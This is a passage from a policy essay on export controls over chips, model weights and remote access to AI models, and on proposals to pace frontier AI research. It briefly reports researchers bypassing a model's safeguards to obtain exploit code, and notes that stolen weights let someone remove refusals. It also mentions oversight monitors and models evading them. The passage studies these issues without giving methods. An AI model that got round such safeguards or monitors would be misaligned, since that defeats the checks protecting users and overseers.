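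Many hacking tools contain encryption, and tools with certain encryption functions fall under older entries that have their own license exception. A seller could therefore have avoided the condition about the owner's authorisation by adding encryption to a controlled tool. The department closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding the same condition to the encryption exception.

### Effects on the surveillance trade

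There is much less evidence about the trade the rule was meant to restrict. According to Just Security, Vupen, which sold zero-day exploits, announced soon after the 2013 change that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. This was a direct response from one of the rule's intended targets, but it was the company's own announcement, and a seller that already dealt mainly with friendly governments may have given up little.

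Hinck reports that after the European Union adopted the controls, there were further revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators, and the EU then tried to strengthen its export law. Wassenaar leaves licensing to each government, which may approve a sale that suits its foreign policy.

Israel, a major exporter of spyware, isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Hinck notes that Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar list automatically. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from the Israeli company Paragon had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. The spyware trade has therefore continued from a country whose law includes the controls. This doesn't show that anyone broke the export rules, because the seller may have had a licence.

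McGuire predicted that the controls would do nothing about the underground market where criminals trade exploits, and this seems likely, since those sellers don't apply for licences. The controls could still have stopped some sales by registered companies. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know which licences governments refused and whether the customers affected then bought similar tools elsewhere.

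## Chip, model-weight and AI access controls since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, the factories and engineers that make those chips, the weights (parameters) of finished models and, for 18 days in June 2026, the use of two models over the internet. Officials can inspect chips at a port, but they have no similar checkpoint for model weights or conversations with a model.

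### The chip thresholds of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to limit China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The data rate matters because operations such as the all-reduce send data between chips throughout training.

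Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training language models, had a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, with a rate of 400. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other key specifications were identical or nearly so. Nvidia later made the H800 by cutting the data rate of its newer H100 by about half. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the H800, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*.

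This was legal, unlike Toshiba Machine's sale of nine-axis mills with a temporary two-axis controller. The 2022 rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the restricted data rate, so a temporary limit like Toshiba's would not have avoided it. Verdict reports that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule was clear enough for a manufacturer to design a product just outside it. A year later, the bureau concluded that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

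### The 2023 formula on a real chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data rate from the test. It kept the processing score but renamed it total processing performance (TPP), and it clarified how to calculate the score because companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". It also added performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres.

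The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. This was also above the 2022 processing threshold, but the chip's low data rate kept it outside the rule. From 2023, a TPP of at least 4,800 alone put a chip in the most restricted tier. A chip also belonged in that tier if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. The A800 met this test too, because it has about 826 square millimetres of silicon and therefore a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

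The density test deals with buyers who replace one large chip with several small ones. The table applies the 2023 thresholds to the A800 and three hypothetical data-centre chips derived from it.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Treatment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Most restricted tier |
| Half the performance on half the area | 2,496 | 413 | 6.04 | Most restricted tier |
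| Half the performance on the full area | 2,496 | 826 | 3.02 | Lower tier |
| A quarter of the performance on a quarter of the area | 1,248 | 206.5 | 6.04 | Outside both tiers |

For chips in the lower tier, an exporter to China could notify the department and wait 25 days for a possible objection instead of applying for a full licence. A designer could still move a chip out of the most restricted tier by making it slower without making it smaller, but the buyer would then need more chips to do the same work.

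The new formula ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. Nvidia's next redesign for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which part of the lower tier began.

The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. This protected sales of gaming hardware, but it made a chip's exemption depend partly on how its maker advertised it.

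### Which factories count as advanced?

The bureau also wanted to stop Chinese factories from making such chips. It listed some specialised machines that always needed a licence for export to China. Most chipmaking equipment is harder to classify because factories use the same kinds of etching and deposition machines for old and new chips, so the rule for this equipment depended on which factory would receive it.

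A factory counted as advanced if it made any of three products:

- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, or from a process of 16/14 nanometres or less
- NAND memory, the type in solid-state drives, with at least 128 layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing of its repeating lines) of 18 nanometres or less.

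Engineers can cut a chip open and check the shape of its transistors or count its memory layers. "14 nanometres" is less reliable because it is a manufacturer's name for a generation of chips and no longer measures any single feature. This is probably why the bureau also included the transistor shape.

Suppose an American company wants to sell an ordinary etching machine to a factory in China. If the seller knows that the factory makes only older 28-nanometre processors, the factory rule requires no licence. If the factory also makes 14-nanometre processors, the seller needs a licence even if the machine is for the older products. It also needs one if it doesn't know what the factory can make. Uncertainty usually helps an exporter under rules that depend on knowledge, but here it triggers the restriction. A similar clause for AI assistance would block nearly every question about training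 code, since the AI developer seldom knows the scale of the project behind the question.

The rule depends on what the seller knows at the time of export, so a factory could buy a machine to make older chips and upgrade later. Engineers can also produce finer features with older equipment by patterning the same layer several times. The definition therefore describes an advanced factory fairly clearly, but gives officials much less control over whether a factory becomes one.

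### Support by US persons

Chip factories need people to install and repair their machines, and the 2022 rule restricted Americans who did this work. US persons, including citizens and permanent residents living abroad, needed a licence to ship equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange its shipment or service it, even if the equipment was foreign-made and otherwise outside American export law.

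Older controls on personal assistance generally applied only when people knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. The bureau argued that the close ties between China's civilian and military industries made this hard to know. It therefore required a licence for the listed activities regardless of what an engineer knew about how the chips would be used.

Universities feared that the words "support" and "facilitating" could cover teaching Chinese students. In 2023 the bureau excluded published information, fundamental research and clerical work from the controls. One commenter objected that Chinese factories could often replace Americans with engineers of other nationalities. Another pointed out that Americans could give up their citizenship, which the bureau warned against but could not prevent.

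The bureau had expected only five licence applications a year under the main part of this provision. The provision may have affected more people than that, because the bureau planned to refuse most applications, so engineers had little reason to apply. Of the chip controls, this one is the closest to a limit on AI research help, since it restricts a skilled person's assistance. It is easier to enforce than a limit on AI help because there are fewer engineers to track, their employers know who they are, and repairs take place at a known address.

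### The rules in force, smuggling and substitutes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, appears to set the current policy on chip sales to China. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

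Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates its TPP as 15,832 (989.5 trillion operations per second times 16 bits), more than three times that of the A800, which Nvidia designed in 2022 to comply with the rule then in force. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, just under the limit. This time, officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing chips.

An exporter has to meet several conditions:

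- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders.
- The buyer must screen the customers who use the chips remotely, and the application must list any such users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

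Laboratory tests would have caught Toshiba's false descriptions, but they can't show who will use a chip after delivery. The revised license review policy covers only direct exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will deny a license when a company wants to send the same chips to China from another country or transfer them within China.

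The change had several motives. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The government also planned to take a 25 percent fee from the sales, according to JD Supra (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a trade-off between national security and commercial competitiveness, since these chips are just below the American frontier.

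There is good evidence that restricted chips reached Chinese users, but no good evidence of how many. In 2023 the bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying them through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. It responded by extending the licence requirement to many other countries. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, partly by using false shipping papers. The total trade could be far larger, because court records cover only the smuggling that was detected.

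The evidence on substitutes is mixed. The bureau acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, and said it had aimed them at items China couldn't make. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted a comment by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the H200. China could do this because its own chips are good enough, or because it is willing to accept worse chips for a while to build up its own industry.

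### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls from chips to the weights of certain advanced models. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. The new rule required a licence to export weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies in closely allied countries. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology.

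The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. This sensibly allowed for foreign availability, but it also meant that one company could narrow the rule for everyone by publishing a strong model's weights.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were to treat it as a new red flag if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted help training a model large enough for the rule to cover. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the total computation used in training much better than a chatbot developer can from a question about code.

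The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The control on weights therefore gives no evidence about compliance, but its threshold is still a useful test of the idea.

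### What a compute threshold captures and misses

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Even if the largest K2-Horizon model used every parameter for every token, its training would have taken about 6 × 375 billion parameters × 15.1 trillion tokens, or 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is about a third of the threshold. The rule would therefore not have covered the model even if the K2 Team had kept its weights private, although the model was among the best open models at the time on coding tests.

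A compute threshold mainly covers expensive projects. The threshold is useful because few organisations can afford such projects and a developer can calculate the total compute before anyone has tested the finished model. It leaves out small projects, since eight A100 chips at full speed would need about 1,270 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

But computing is only a rough guide to capability. As training methods improve, developers can make equally capable models with fewer operations. Distilling a model or removing its refusals can also take far less computing than training it did, so a threshold that counted only that later work would miss some of the less restricted models that cause concern. The threshold would also apply equally to careful and careless developers.

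The threshold is even less suitable for deciding whether to answer a question about training code, because the training run that would exceed it may not have started.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The next American control on AI models restricted access to them over the internet. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The 2022 chip rule, by contrast, required no licence for sharing restricted chip technology with foreign nationals in the United States.

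The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A payment card or IP address may suggest a user's location, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the government had not meant to exclude.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The directive therefore concerned cybersecurity and was unrelated to Anthropic's own restriction on frontier model development.

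Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This argument from foreign availability seems strong for the reported examples. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and it ran its tests after the order. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that the same method would unlock something worse.

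*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The article also describes a new programme through which outside researchers can report ways around the safeguards. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about misuse.

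On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The government had withdrawn the nationality requirement and Anthropic had changed what the model would do for all its users, but nobody had solved the problem of verifying nationality.

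### Licensing without published criteria

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, emphasises that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

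Events soon cast doubt on the disclaimer. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under government pressure and objected to making the process a long-term default. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from the restricted release that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary programme worked as compulsory preapproval.

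The legal basis is unclear. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system through this order, because the order invokes no law that authorises one. The government used its separate export-control powers against Anthropic, but OpenAI complied with a request. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill has good reason to comply even if it could win in court.

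The criteria are no clearer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the directive was motivated more by the administration's long feud with Anthropic than by fear of the model. This is hard to test without a published standard, though the similar treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Lawfare also described the system as de facto licensing and said there were still "many open questions" about it.

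A developer therefore can't tell from public documents which models need approval, or how serious a flaw must be before the government withdraws one. Nvidia, by contrast, could calculate whether a chip needed a licence. The secrecy may make it harder for companies to design models just under a limit, as Nvidia did with its A800 chip. But it also prevents honest companies from planning, and outsiders from checking whether the government treats competitors alike.

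Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has proposed part of it. The proposal would score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator would still have to decide what total score justifies withdrawing a model, and who does the scoring.

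### What an enforcer can observe

These controls concern objects that leave very different evidence.

| | Chip or chipmaking machine | File of weights | Remote conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can inspect | The object, its papers and its measured performance | Little, unless they already know where a copy is | Little, unless the provider shares its records |
| What the supplier can see | The buyer and delivery address | Transfers from its own computers | Every request and answer, but often not the real user or purpose |
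| What the supplier can do later | Withhold parts and repairs | Almost nothing about a copy | Close the account, but not take back an answer |

The weights of a model with 375 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on a portable drive. A thief can copy them without removing the original, and the copy needs no maintenance from the developer. A licence requirement may deter a company from sending weights to a foreign partner, but it does little to prevent theft unless the developer also has good security.

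A chatbot provider can see far more of how its product is used than a machine-tool maker could, and it can stop before giving an answer. But it has trouble knowing who is asking. Chip controls increasingly have the same weakness, because a Chinese company can rent a restricted chip in another country without importing it. The 2026 chip rule therefore calls for lists of remote users. A data-centre operator can compile such a list for a few large customers on long contracts, but a chatbot provider would have to do so for millions of people, including resellers' customers.

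## Limits on AI research by developers and by treaty

A restriction on outside users, like the one on Claude Fable 5, leaves the developer free to use its own best model for AI research. Soon after the launch, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI proposed the reverse, that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research but should let everyone else do so (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard argued that the frontier would then not advance, because nobody would be using the best model to push past it. He also expected the rule to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

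Howard doesn't want to slow AI self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone. The proposal was for companies that do want to slow it, which Howard thinks should restrict themselves first.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Howard directly. The best reply is that the frontier could still advance, because a rival could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some test and company B's scores 95. A stops using its model for research, but B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B is now the leader and has to stop using its own model for research, but A can use B's model to reach 110. The rule would halt progress only if no rival could catch up, even with the best model to help. Yet American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted in *Amodei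 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The rule might still slow progress if the leader had the best researchers or the most chips, and it would do more to spread power, Howard's other aim. But it would help careless rivals as much as careful ones. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson justified the company's own policy on national-security grounds, saying that adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips.

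Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. This gives a careful company a reason to stay ahead, but any leading company can believe it is careful and apply the same reasoning to itself.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two limits on Anthropic's own work. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

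The other limit is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This phrase is the closest Anthropic comes to defining capabilities research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the commitment.

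The definition depends on purpose. If an Anthropic engineer asked the new model to find a missing all-reduce in the code for the next Claude, the definition would seem to cover the request. It wouldn't cover the same request if the code were for an experiment on detecting deception. Many projects have both purposes, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The definition also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic could train the next model on the new model's answers, or when training counts as finished for a model that the company keeps adjusting.

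A rule about purpose is easier to apply to a company's own employees than to strangers online. Anthropic knows which project each employee works on and can inspect the results. Outsiders can't, but Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check a sample of the model's uses during the 14 days, though they would need a more detailed definition to judge them consistently.

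The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it says this is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. When the run starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic could well lose customers because of the delay, even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

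The same modelling suggests that a waiting period would do more, as long as developers applied it to every new model. Amodei recommends that legislation start with 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

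| Wait before each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. If superintelligence were six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock estimate. Their figures and Lifland's come from the same model of how AI speeds up research, so they aren't independent evidence, and Lifland describes the uncertainty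 as high. Both sets of figures put the delay from 14-day waits at weeks, whereas Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's proposal concerns the capabilities of finished models. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

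To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. In the illustration below, two models read "The cat sat on the mat", and the tester scores the last four words, treating each as one token.

| Actual next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
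| mat | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Log-perplexity** | **1.04** | **0.87** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.83** | **2.38** |

The tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. For model A, this gives (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4, or 1.04. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity, which is 2.83 for model A. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Model B is better because it gave the word "on" a higher probability.

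OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

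*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

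Such a limit could take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one.

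A perplexity limit avoids the question of what counts as AI research. Anyone could fix the missing all-reduce, with or without AI assistance, as long as the resulting model stayed within the limit. The limit also applies to the result of training, whereas the compute threshold in the US export rule applied to the amount of computing used, so a developer that found a much more efficient training method would still have to stop at the same perplexity.

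Log-perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies because their models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, each with negative log-probabilities that sum to 100. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, but note that Pachocki didn't name anyone to judge compliance.

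### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

First, perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can make it much more capable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

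Kaplan also warned that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from legitimate changes such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time.

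Kaplan's remaining concern was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks for training models) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also look for better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If the limit were later relaxed, they could apply these methods all at once.

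Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with public weights and equal perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). On this estimate, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models.

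These objections show that a perplexity limit would be incomplete, but halving the speed of progress would be a much larger effect than the AI Futures Project expects from Anthropic's training delay. Larsen and colleagues favour the limit even as it stands, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

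### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold for automated AI research, which Fable 5 did not reach. The threshold is met when a model can replace the company's researchers or when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

If the best models had been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, a doubling would mean gaining 30 points a year for long enough that one unusually good release couldn't explain it. A figure like this is easier to check than a list of research tasks, but it doesn't show the cause. A company that buys far more chips might double its pace with little help from AI. AI might also do most of the research while the pace stays the same, because each further improvement is harder to find.

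The result also depends on which measure of progress the company uses. By log-perplexity, OpenAI's progress has become about seven times faster since early 2026, far more than a doubling. A capability index could show a much smaller change for the same models. The faster trend also covers less than a year, and it wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

The Fable 5 card mostly gave evidence that the model was unreliable. This is good evidence against full replacement but weaker evidence about speed, since an unreliable assistant can still save an engineer a lot of time. Anthropic's August estimate that its research was faster, but not yet twice as fast, is more relevant to the pace of progress, but outsiders can't reproduce it without knowing how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

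A sustained doubling of the pace of progress also becomes visible only after it has lasted a while. If Anthropic needed six months of results to confirm one, it would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

Anthropic's commitments about what happens when a model crosses such a threshold have become less definite. Its earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this with more flexible responses in early 2026. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The November delay shows that Anthropic will still sometimes slow down, but it chooses when and for how long.

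### A draft treaty against AI research

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees at several companies asked the US government for help with this competitive pressure. They wanted it to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Lifland goes further and argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

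The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility.

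The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 US export rule. The largest K2-Horizon model, at roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would have been at 34 times the limit. An engineer running eight A100 chips at full speed would reach the monitored range in about 46 days and the ban in almost 13 years.

A compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now would fit under the limit in a little over three years. The draft therefore restricts research as well, including work on:

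- methods that make frontier models more capable, or cheaper to develop or run
- training that is spread across many sites or suited to consumer hardware
- better AI chips and ways of manufacturing them.

An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. A company whose AI model helped with it might therefore be breaking the rules too, which would make a developer's voluntary restriction a legal duty.

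People could keep using existing models, and the compute limits would not apply to training runs below the monitored range. The international body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations and for fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Inspectors would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or work in neighbouring fields, and track where they are employed. The international body could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. These measures focus on people because research leaves less physical evidence than a large data centre does.

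One objection is that the restricted category is too broad. Read literally, it would cover the Swiss engineers who made a GPU program for Apertus about 20 percent faster, because their work made a model cheaper to train. Fixing the missing all-reduce probably wouldn't count, because it restores a known method, but a new tool for finding such faults might. Safety researchers whose methods also made models more useful would have the same difficulty as under Anthropic's waiting period. The international body could settle individual cases, but it would have to keep up with a fast-moving field, which the Pentagon failed to do with its list of critical technologies. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching training methods would also invite free-speech challenges like those Bernstein and Junger brought over encryption.

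Governments could also hide research from inspectors. A few people can test a new training method on small models, as the K2 Team did before its main run, and a government that wanted to cheat could conceal their work. It would still need a large cluster to train a frontier model with the results, and inspectors would be much more likely to find the cluster. The research ban is therefore most useful if inspectors can also find the chips. Even imperfect enforcement might slow progress by preventing researchers from publishing openly and recruiting others. But enforcement would require governments to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong, and some governments might use that power for other purposes.

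The political obstacles may be the greatest, and Scher and colleagues accept that the will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That concern is a stronger argument against a pause by one country than against an agreement that also binds China, but it would apply to both if China could cheat undetected.

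Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Developers have since released much more capable models, including some with public weights, and inspectors could not recall every copy of those weights.

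## What the cases share and where they differ

MIRI's draft treaty combines a compute threshold with a list of banned research and lets an international body decide the exceptions. Rule-makers in the other cases used much the same methods, and the table compares the results.

| Case | What it controls | Basis of the line | What the enforcer can observe | Harmless work affected | Dangerous work missed | Alternative supply | Repair |
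|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
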